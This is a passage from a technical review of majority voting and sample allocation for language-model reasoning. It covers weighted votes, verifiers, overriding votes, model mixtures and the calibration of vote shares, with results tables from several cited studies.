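Suppose the budget is 16 samples for four questions. An even split gives each question four. Nguyen's method first draws two samples for each question. If the samples agree on two of the questions, the other two share the remaining eight and end up with six each.

If the first round draws more than two samples per question, the method can distinguish more finely between questions. It converts the disagreement among each question's samples into a rough success probability $p$, then assigns further samples one at a time to the question with the highest $p(1-p)^m$, where $m$ is the number of samples that question already has. This is the chance that the question's next sample is its first correct one.

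*PETS* (2026) divides a sample budget by a different measure, the chance that a finite vote gives the same answer as an unlimited one. It repeatedly gives samples to the question where they would raise this chance the most. With two possible answers, going from one vote to three raises the chance by 4.3 points if the likelier answer has a probability of 95%, by 8.4 points at 70%, and by only 1.0 point at 52%. The samples therefore go mostly to moderately hard questions, since easy questions need few votes and the closest ones would use many samples for little gain.

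Nguyen compared these methods on five sets of reasoning questions, mostly mathematics, with an average budget of four samples per question. The table shows average accuracy for three of the five models.

| Model | One sample | Even split | Adaptive-Consistency | PETS | Nguyen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
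| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 62.9 |

Across all five models, Nguyen's method beat the even split by 2.3 points on average, mostly at budgets of four to eight samples per question. Adaptive-Consistency was slightly ahead on GSM8K for all three models in the table. PETS did worse than the even split, but Nguyen ran it as a rival method on a very small budget, so this is weak evidence against it.

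Agreement between two samples is also weak evidence that a question needs no more samples. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two samples agree 58% of the time, and in about 16% of those cases they agree on the less likely answer. The question then gets no more samples, so that answer stands. A first round of three or four samples would catch more of these cases but leave less of the budget for the second round.

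Nguyen's formula also targets at least one correct sample per question, not a correct vote. The two goals are similar when each question has a few samples, but as the number grows, the formula favours questions on which the model is rarely right and voting doesn't help.

Dividing a budget this way works only when the questions are available together, as in a benchmark run or an overnight batch. A system that answers users one at a time can't move samples from an easy question to a hard one that hasn't arrived yet, so it needs a stopping rule with an upper limit.

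## Weighting the votes, checking them, or adding other models

Better sampling and stopping rules can bring a vote up to its limit accuracy but no further, because they only help find the model's most likely answer. Going beyond that limit takes more than counting equal votes. A program can weight some votes more than others, check the winning answer by another method, or add votes from a different model.

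### Weighting by text probability

A weighted vote replaces the count with a sum:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

A plain vote sets every $w_i$ to 1. Before anyone inspects them, samples from one model with one prompt are all equally likely to be right, so unequal weights can help only if they are related to which samples are right.

The most obvious weight for a vote is the probability the model gave to the sample's text. In the original self-consistency experiment, a plain count did as well as this weighting or better. A possible reason is that the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens, so small differences per token compound. If two texts of 100 tokens have average log-probabilities per token of −0.30 and −0.35, the first gets 148 times the weight of the second, and the vote in effect returns the answer of the most likely text. Averaging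 the log-probability over the length of the text avoids this, but the weights become 0.74 and 0.70, which are so close that the result is nearly always the same as a plain vote's.

Weighting by probability also counts probability twice, because likely chains of thought already turn up more often among the samples. On average, an answer's weighted total is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of the chains that lead to it. Suppose one chain with a probability of 10% ends in 14, and sixty chains with a probability of 1% each end in 18. A plain vote favours 18 by 60% to 10%. The sums of squares are 0.010 for 14 and 0.006 for 18, so the weighted vote picks 14.

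Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how the probability of a response relates to its correctness for Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct, most clearly on MATH500. But among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation was negative as often as positive, and its average was positive only on MATH500. A high probability is therefore a sign that the question is easy for the model, but it gives little help in choosing between answers to that question. The correlation within a question tended to be stronger when more of the responses were correct, but a plain majority vote already works well on those questions.

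Zenn and Geiping found that probability-weighted votes often did worse than plain ones on Qwen3 models. They also took plain votes over samples drawn from a sharpened distribution that favours likely texts. This mostly improved accuracy on MATH500 and mostly lowered it on GPQA and MMLU.

### Weighting by the model's confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, proposed a method called CISC, which uses the model's own judgement of each response. The program asks the model whether a response is correct and takes the probability it gives to "True" as the confidence $c_i$. It then turns the confidences into weights that add up to 1:

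$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{c}_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $T$ controls how much confidence affects the vote, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Suppose three samples give 18 with a confidence of 0.4 each, and two give 14 with a confidence of 0.9 each. At $T = 2$ the answer 18 wins with 54% of the weight. At $T = 0.5$ the answer 14 wins with 64%. The winner changes at about $T = 1.2$, so a user has to choose $T$ using labelled questions.

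Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* that CISC matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average. This is a smaller gain than it sounds, because the accuracy of a plain vote rises so slowly as samples are added. In the GPT-4 test on MATH described earlier, using 40% fewer samples (24 instead of 40) lowered accuracy only from 59.95% to 59.40%. A weighting method that added about half a point would therefore save 40% of the samples.

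*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses confidence more cautiously. If $s_i$ is the confidence in a sample and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence on calibration data, the weight is

$$w_i = \max\big(1,\; e^{\lambda (s_i - \mu)/\sigma}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. A confident sample can count for more than one vote, but a doubtful one never counts for less.

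### Learning how to rank the answers

Marina and colleagues went further and trained a small model to rank the candidate answers. Their method, RISC, groups the samples by final answer and computes five features for each answer:

- The answer's vote share divided by the winner's vote share. If the leader has 8 votes and another answer has 6, the second gets 0.75.
- The length of the answer in characters.
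- The squared distance $\lVert v_a - \bar{v} \rVert^2$ between the answer's embedding $v_a$, a numerical summary of its meaning, and the average embedding $\bar{v}$ of all the sampled answers.
- How far the oddest step in the reasoning strays from the rest of its chain, averaged over the chains that reach this answer.
- How many intermediate stages the chains that reach this answer have in common.

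A set of decision trees $f$ combines the five features into a score, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Training uses questions with known answers and adjusts the trees to score correct answers above wrong ones. A plain vote is the special case in which the score depends only on the first feature.

The table shows the gains for Llama 3.1 8B. PopQA and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions, many of which are about obscure subjects or require combining two facts. The percentages are relative to the accuracy of a plain vote, so a 6% gain on an accuracy of 40% is 2.4 percentage points. The last column compares the 10 samples RISC uses with the number a plain vote needs for the same accuracy.

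| Benchmark | Gain with 5 samples | With 50 | With 99 | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 6.1% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 71% |
| HotpotQA | 6.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 50% |
| MATH500 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 29% |

On the two factual benchmarks, RISC with enough samples was more accurate than a plain vote of any size up to 99. But it needs labelled training questions similar to those it will be used on. Rankers trained on either set of factual questions did substantially worse on MATH500 than one trained on mathematics. Marina and colleagues tested only two models, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

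I would also be careful with the factual results because the test marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer, which longer answers are more likely to do. Answer length was one of the two features that mattered most on these benchmarks, so the trees may partly have learned how the marking works.

### The test of 280 combinations

Althoubi tested whether seven weighting methods beat a plain vote over eight samples. Six methods each used one signal as the weight: agreement, text probability, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the length of the reasoning, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The seventh used a fitted combination of all six. With eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons.

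If no method had any effect, about 14 of the 280 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, but only five did. Althoubi applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002. It was 0.016, so no method significantly beat the plain vote.

This is weaker evidence against weighting than it appears. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 64,566 of 65,576 cases (98.5%), so each comparison had fewer than four disagreements on average. Even if weighting were right in four out of four disagreements, luck alone would produce that result 6% of the time. Most of the 280 tests therefore couldn't have detected a benefit on their own.

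When the weighted and plain votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. That gain may be real, but it's too small to matter for most uses.

Weights rarely change the result because most votes aren't close. If every weight is between 0.5 and 1, an answer with more than twice as many votes as any other can't lose. With eight samples, such weights can overturn a 4 to 3 vote but not a 6 to 2 vote.

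The signals were also unreliable across models. Althoubi fitted the combined method separately for each model. A higher probability for the final answer's tokens counted against the answer for all four reasoning models, but in favour of it for three of the four non-reasoning models. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-8B reversed the sign of the weight. A weight that helps one model can therefore hurt another, or the same model in a different mode. The fitted combination relied mostly on agreement, and it was no better than agreement alone at telling right answers from wrong ones on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted on.

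#### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to. CISC's main claim concerns the number of samples, and a half-point gain in accuracy could account for it. RISC's gains are larger, but mostly on factual questions with free-form answers, where a plain vote may count "Austen" and "Jane Austen" as different answers. RISC compares answers by meaning, which can recover some of those split votes. Althoubi's benchmarks had mathematical or multiple-choice answers, which a program can match exactly, so there were fewer split votes to recover.

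RISC used up to 99 samples from a small model, while Althoubi used eight samples from models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some of those models were right on over 95% of their MATH-500 samples, so few votes were close enough for weights to matter. These differences don't fully explain the results, since RISC also gained with five samples and on mathematics. Althoubi also didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

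A plain vote is a sensible default for answers that a program can match exactly. Someone who already has labelled questions can test a weighted vote on stored samples with almost no extra computation. They should merge equivalent answers first, because that may provide most of the benefit.

### Why a verifier needs the right answer only once

Best-of-N selection, which returns the sample that a verifier scores highest, can succeed where majority voting fails. In their study of varied prompts, Wang and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples, majority voting succeeds exactly when the correct answer is the most likely one, while best-of-N with a perfect verifier succeeds whenever the correct answer has a probability above zero.

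Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over 40 samples will almost never choose the correct answer. But a perfect verifier would find it whenever it appeared at least once among the 40, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^{40} = 87\%$.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and drawing more samples gives them more chances to do so. Suppose a model solves a question 20% of the time, and 1% of its samples contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. Selection then succeeds only if at least one sample is correct and none is of the misleading kind, which has the probability

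$$0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

| Samples | 1 | 5 | 14 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a correct answer | 20% | 64% | 83% | 37% | 2% |

A rare mistake by the verifier hardly matters with 14 samples but can ruin the result with 400. Voting doesn't have this weakness, because an answer that appears in 1% of samples can't win a vote against one that appears in 20%. Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder version of this decline when their verifier chose from more than 400 solutions. Marina and colleagues also tested a method that picks the response with the most varied internal representation, and it sometimes became less accurate with more samples. They attribute this to unusual responses with extreme scores, which are more likely to appear in larger samples.

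#### Voting against judges and reward models

Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among five samples. The judge in the table is the model that wrote the answers. It reads the last 5,000 characters of each piece of reasoning and chooses the best. The reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, is a separate model trained to score responses. A perfect selector would pick a correct answer whenever one was present.

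| Model and benchmark | One at random | Judge | Reward model | Vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 67.7 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH500 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
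| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 92.7 |

Majority voting came first or within a point of first every time, without the extra computation. On MATH500 it was already within 0.3 points of the perfect selector, so no verifier could have added much. The 16-point gap on GPQA is harder to interpret because, with four options and five samples, a model that is guessing will often hit the correct letter at least once, and the perfect selector is then scored as correct.

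The reward model dates from 2024 and the judges from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A verifier that can check an answer directly, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof, makes few of the mistakes described above, so it can pick out a correct sample even when correct samples are rare. Voting is most useful when no such verifier exists.

### Overriding the vote

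A program can also use a second opinion, keeping the vote's answer unless there is strong evidence for another one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a change from a wrong answer to a correct one a rescue, and a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a regression. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

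Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing.

They tested three open reasoning models, R1-8B (an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 150 problems from five mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026. Each model first voted over 16 samples. On average, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer was among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time, so choosing better among the samples could add at most 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so correcting most errors required new answers.

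Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses, and replaced the vote's answer only if at least $k$ of them agreed on the same alternative. They tried three sources for the extra responses:

- More reasoning from the same model, with the same prompt.
- Programs written by the same model. The instructions required each program to calculate the answer, for example by exhaustive search, and Ma and Zhang ran it to get the result.
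- Reasoning from one of the other two models, which they call the helper.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the eight responses | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| A more accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
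| A less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the answer, as we should expect, because the new responses come from the same answer distribution as the old ones. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses agreed with the wrong answer 31% of the time. They were too divided to support any answer 60% of the time, and supported a different answer only 4.5% of the time. The eight responses would have been just as useful as ordinary votes.

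Programs did better because running code replaces the model's own calculations with the computer's. When five of eight had to agree, there were 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed all the regressions and reduced rescues by only 0.22 per 100. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The predictions never changed an answer, so the gain came from execution, though it involved only five different questions.

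Under the six-of-eight rule, programs corrected only about one wrong vote in eight. On 40% of the questions with a wrong vote, fewer than six programs produced a usable answer. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem if the model misunderstood the question.

Requiring more responses to agree reduced both rescues and regressions, but it didn't make the remaining changes more likely to be rescues. With a more accurate helper, 84% of changes were rescues when seven responses had to agree, and 54% when all eight did. The unanimous changes involved only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance. Unanimous programs produced no regressions, but this is also weak evidence because they changed answers on only eight questions.

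Asking a model to judge existing answers was less reliable. Ma and Zhang had each model judge its five leading answers four times. The gain was 0.1 points when they changed an answer only if all four judgments rejected it and all four accepted the same alternative. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, raised R1-8B's results by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered them by 1.1 on another.

### How a mixture of models can win votes that each model loses

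A program can also pool votes from several models. With a single sample, pooling doesn't help, because the expected accuracy of a mixture is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, which can't exceed the best model's accuracy. With many samples, voting over the mixture can beat voting with any one of the models. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. The first answers 17 the other 60% of the time, and the second answers 23. With enough samples, a vote using either model alone will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. If half of the samples come from each model, the correct answer gets about 40% of the votes and each wrong answer gets about 30%, so the correct answer wins. If both models gave the same wrong answer, mixing them wouldn't help.

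Komiyama and colleagues worked out how to find the best weights. Their program picks model $i$ for each sample with probability $w_i$, so the answer distribution of the mixture is the weighted average of the models' distributions. With unlimited samples, the correct answer $g$ to question $q$ beats a wrong answer $j$ if

$$\sum_i w_i \big(p_{i,g}^{q} - p_{i,j}^{q}\big) > 0$$

where $p_{i,j}^{q}$ is the probability that model $i$ gives the answer $j$ to question $q$. Each such condition cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary. The weights that solve one question therefore form a region with flat sides, and the best weights lie where the largest number of these regions overlap.

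Finding that place is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good software exists. The variable $y_q$ is 1 if the mixture answers question $q$ correctly and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_{w,\,y} \sum_q y_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_q w \ge -M(1-y_q), \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The matrix $A_q$ has one row for each wrong answer $j$, containing the differences $p_{i,g}^{q} - p_{i,j}^{q}$ for all the models. If $y_q$ is 1, the correct answer must beat or tie every wrong answer. If $y_q$ is 0, the large constant $M$ removes this condition. Many sets of weights can be equally good, so Komiyama and colleagues choose the one farthest from the boundaries, which should work better when samples are limited. Standard software can handle about ten models and a thousand questions.

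#### The AIME 2025 example

Komiyama and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B reaches a limit accuracy of 90.0% and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reaches 73.0%, while a mixture of the two reaches 93.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the mixture solved just one more than GPT-OSS-20B alone, 28 instead of 27.

Their detailed example instead pairs GPT-OSS-20B with Phi-4-reasoning, taking 70% of the samples from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi. This mixture also reaches 93.3%, and the extra problem it solves is number 30, whose answer is 240. GPT-OSS-20B gives 240 in 16.5% of samples and 188 more often. Phi gives 240 in 30% of samples, more often than any other answer, which adds enough votes to put 240 ahead. The mixture also has to keep solving the problems that GPT-OSS-20B already solves, such as number 22, which GPT-OSS-20B got right in all 85 of its samples but Phi usually gets wrong.

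The 93.3% is the highest accuracy that any weights achieve on the same 30 problems, so it doesn't measure how well a mixture does on new ones. On the problems used to choose the weights, the best mixture can never do worse than the best single model, because one option is to give that model all the weight. A small gain on those problems is therefore weak evidence of a gain on new ones.

Komiyama and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing weights on AIME 2024 and applying them to AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its strongest member in 106 (64%) of all 165 three-model combinations and did worse in 59. The 106 include ties, so the share of combinations that improved may be well below 64%. If the strongest member was identified from its 2025 results, the comparison was a hard one for the mixture, because a user choosing a model beforehand wouldn't have known which would do best.

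### Errors that models share

A mixture of models can gain more when its members make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers, so choosing strong models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent votes.

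The answer to problem 15 of AIME 2025, for example, is 735, but GPT-OSS-20B never found it in 85 samples, nor did Phi-4-reasoning in 160. The most common answer from both was 147. No weighting of their votes could have solved the problem, and someone who saw two models from different companies agree on 147 might well have trusted it.

Even when a second model improves a vote, the combination should be compared with the better model alone, as Ma and Zhang did for their helper models. The table shows the three pairs in which the helper was more accurate, using the five-of-eight rule, which favoured the combination most.

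| Base model (16 samples) | Helper (8 samples) | Base alone | Combined | Helper alone, same 8 samples | Helper alone, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

In the first two rows, the combination gained 7 and 14 points over the base model, but a vote over the helper's eight samples alone was at least as accurate, so the 16 samples from the weaker model added nothing. Only the third pair, whose models were close in accuracy, beat the stronger model. It gained 1.8 points over a 16-sample vote, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +4.4, so the gain could be chance.

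A related approach calls a stronger model only when a weaker one seems unsure. Althoubi reports that Ding (2026) tried this with three sizes of model and scored 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always using the middle size.

Mixing is therefore most promising for models that are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. With stored samples from each model on the same labelled questions, a user can measure each model's accuracy and count how often the models' most common answers are wrong in the same way. The user can then choose weights on half of the questions and compare the mixture with the best single model on the other half, at the same total cost. If one model is clearly better than the others, the extra samples should probably all come from it.

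## Reading vote shares as probabilities

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, with 7 votes for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A's 70% vote share estimates how often the model gives A, which may be very different from the probability that A is correct.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

- The model probability, $p(a \mid x)$, is the chance that one more sample would end in answer $a$.
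- The vote share, $N_a/n$, is the fraction of the $n$ samples that did end in $a$. It estimates the model probability.
- The truth probability is the chance that $a$ is the correct answer. For a single question, A is either correct or not, so this number only makes sense for a group of questions, as the fraction on which such an answer turns out to be right.

Drawing more samples doesn't bring the probability that the model gives an answer closer to the probability that the answer is correct. At temperature zero, for example, the model gives one answer to each question with 100% probability, and many of those answers are wrong.

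The model probabilities are calibrated if answers that the model gives with probability $q$ are correct a fraction $q$ of the time, for every value of $q$:

$$P\big(a \text{ is correct} \mid p(a \mid x) = q\big) = q$$

For vote shares to be calibrated, when the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer must be wrong on 30% of such questions. Sampling does not guarantee this. If a model gave the correct answer 70% of the time on every question, then with enough samples the winning answer's share would settle at 70%, but that answer would always be right.

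*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for large crowds of voters. It assumes that votes are independent given the true answer, and that each possible true answer leads to its own fixed pattern of vote shares. The shares can then be calibrated only if the average voter is almost never wrong. The voters in the paper are different people or different models. Repeated samples from one model aren't independent in this way, because a hard question makes all of them more likely to be wrong. A single model's vote shares can therefore be calibrated, but whether they are depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

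### Error from a limited number of samples

With $n$ samples, vote shares are multiples of $1/n$. Five samples can only give shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so the share can't equal a model probability of 70%. The share also varies by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the model's probability of giving the answer. When $p$ is 70%, the standard error is 14 points with ten samples and 7 points with forty.

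The winner's share has a further problem, which is that it is too high on average. The share of an answer picked in advance is right on average, but the winner is whichever answer had the most luck as well as the most probability. Take two answers with a model probability of 50% each. Five samples split 5–0 in 6.25% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 3–2 in 62.5%, so the average winning share is

$$0.0625 \times 1 + 0.3125 \times 0.8 + 0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.69$$

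When two answers are about equally likely, the winner's vote share tends to overstate its probability. If each has a probability of 50%, the average winning share is 69% with five samples, 62% with ten and 56% with forty. The bias almost disappears when one answer is far ahead. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the average winning share with five samples is 90.2%.

A gambler looking for the number a roulette wheel favours faces the same difficulty, since some number will come up most often even if the wheel is fair. *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015) lists this problem among the uses of estimating the largest of several probabilities, and develops confidence intervals for that largest probability because the usual theory doesn't apply directly.

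Stopping rules make the upward bias in the leading answer's vote share worse, because they tend to stop when the leader has been lucky. If a rule stops when the first four votes agree, it gives a share of 100% on about one in eight questions where the model is evenly split between two answers. Shares from such a rule shouldn't be compared with shares from a fixed number of samples.

Ten unanimous votes only support a model probability above about 0.74 for the winning answer, at 95% confidence. If the model probability of that answer is $p$, all ten samples agree on it with probability $p^{10}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.74. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the same equation for an event that never occurs in $n$ trials, here a vote for any other answer. At 95% confidence, the event's probability is below roughly $3/n$, a bound known as the rule of three.

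| Unanimous votes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on the model probability | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Like the certificates for stopping early, these limits concern only the model probability, not whether the answer is right.

### Answers with no votes

Option D received no votes, so its share is zero. But, as *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) points out, $N$ samples can't resolve probabilities below $1/N$. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general problem. Each answer's share is right on average, but the shares together assign all the probability to answers that have appeared, leaving nothing for the "missing mass", the total probability of the answers that haven't.

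A vote share of zero matters when someone treats the shares as probabilities. The log score, a common way to grade probabilities, gives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer, so the penalty is infinite if the correct answer received no votes.

The usual remedy is smoothing. With a Dirichlet prior, the program acts as if each of the $m$ options had already received $\beta$ votes:

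$$\tilde{p}(a) = \frac{N_a + \beta}{n + m\beta}$$

| Option | Votes | Raw share | Smoothed, β = 0.5 | Smoothed, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.571 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.208 | 0.214 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

With β = 0.5, the log score penalty is 3.2 if D is correct. Smoothing also lowers the winner's share, which offsets some of its upward bias. The choice of β matters with ten votes but hardly at all with many. If a hundred votes split in the same proportions, β = 1 would give A 0.683 and D 0.010. A large β works poorly when the model would almost always give the same answer, because with β = 1 ten unanimous votes give that answer only 0.79.

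An open-ended question has no fixed list of options. The prior that Komiyama and colleagues use in their stopping rule allows for this by assigning probability $N_a/(n+\alpha)$ to each answer that has appeared and $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ to all unseen answers together. With their α of 0.3, the three answers above get probabilities of 0.680, 0.194 and 0.097, and the remaining 0.029 goes to unseen answers.

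This unseen probability depends only on the number of samples, so it would be 2.9% even if all ten answers were different. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the votes. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it as the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. That is 10% for the 7–2–1 vote, 100% for ten different answers, and zero for ten unanimous votes, where the prior's 2.9% is more sensible. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses estimates of the unseen probability to allow for correct answers that a language model hasn't yet produced.

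### How sharpening can hide behind better accuracy

Suppose that on a large group of questions, a model gives its three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If these are calibrated, the likeliest answer is correct on 60% of the questions, the next on 30% and the last on 10%. One sample is right when it lands on whichever answer is correct, which happens with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

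An unlimited vote is right 60% of the time. In general, if $p_k$ is the model probability of the $k$-th likeliest answer and $t_k$ its truth probability, then within such a group of questions

$$A_1 = \sum_k p_k t_k, \qquad A_\infty = t_1$$

Suppose more training sharpens the model's probabilities of giving each of three answers to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, while the probabilities that those answers are correct stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A single sample is then correct with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.58.

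| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability of the likeliest answer | 60% | 95% |
| One sample is right | 46% | 58% |
| Unlimited vote is right | 60% | 60% |
| Two samples disagree | 54% | 10% |

Sharpening would raise the score by 12 points on a benchmark that scores one sample per question, although the model's best guess would be no better than before. Voting would then add less than 2 points, down from 14. The winning answer's vote share could no longer be read as a probability, because it would be 95% for answers that are right 60% of the time. Sharpening would also make two wrong samples more likely to match, as Althoubi found for reasoning mode.

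The same formulas show that large gains from voting suggest the vote shares are too low. In a calibrated model, voting adds $p_1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ to accuracy, which is at most $p_1 - p_1^2$ and therefore at most 25 points. The gain approaches 25 points only if the leading answer has a probability of 50% and the rest is spread over many other answers. With two possible answers, the limit is 12.5 points.

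On AIME 2025, majority voting raised the accuracy of Datarus-R1-14B from 37% to 60%, a gain close to the 25-point limit. If the model were calibrated, the leading answers would have an average vote share of 60%, and single-sample accuracy would be at least 0.6² = 36%. It could be as low as 37% only if almost every problem had a leading answer with a share near 60% and no other answer with a large share. Real problems vary more than that, so the vote shares probably understated accuracy on this test, though 30 problems are too few to be sure.

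### Disagreement between two samples

In the calibrated example, two samples agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, which is also the chance that one sample is right. For any calibrated distribution, the rate at which two samples disagree equals the error rate of one sample.

To see why, list every possible answer to each of $D$ questions and group these question–answer pairs by model probability. Let $N_q$ be the number of pairs with probability $q$. Calibration means that $qN_q$ of them are correct. A sample lands on each correct one with probability $q$, so the group contributes $q \times qN_q$ correct answers on average. Two samples both land on a given pair with probability $q^2$, so the group contributes $q^2N_q$ agreements, which is the same number. Adding up the groups gives

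$$A_1 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_q q\,(qN_q) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_q q^2 N_q = P(\text{two samples agree})$$

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed with each other on 30.7% of the images. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the vote shares of many such networks are calibrated, and that the gap between the rates can't exceed a measure of the calibration error. It also notes that the result covers two answers drawn from one network's output probabilities, which is what sampling a language model twice produces.

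Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using this equality to measure accuracy without correct answers is circular, because the equality depends on calibration for the questions at hand, and checking that requires their correct answers. Kirsch and Gal also found that groups of image networks became less well calibrated as the networks disagreed more, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. The equality fails in the sharpening example, where two samples disagree 10% of the time but one sample is wrong 42% of the time.

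Even if the winning answer's probability is calibrated, two samples may not disagree as often as one sample is wrong. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The most likely answer is calibrated, but one sample is wrong 58% of the time, while two samples disagree 54% of the time.

The identity is more useful as a check in a pilot test with known answers. If samples disagree much less often than they are wrong, the vote shares are too high overall. Equal rates don't prove calibration, because shares that are too high on some questions can cancel shares that are too low on others. With $n$ samples per question, the agreement rate should be computed over pairs of different samples:

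$$\frac{\sum_a N_a(N_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This gives 0.49 for the 7–2–1 vote. Summing the squared vote shares gives 0.54, which is too high because it also counts each sample as agreeing with itself.

### Other ways to summarise the votes

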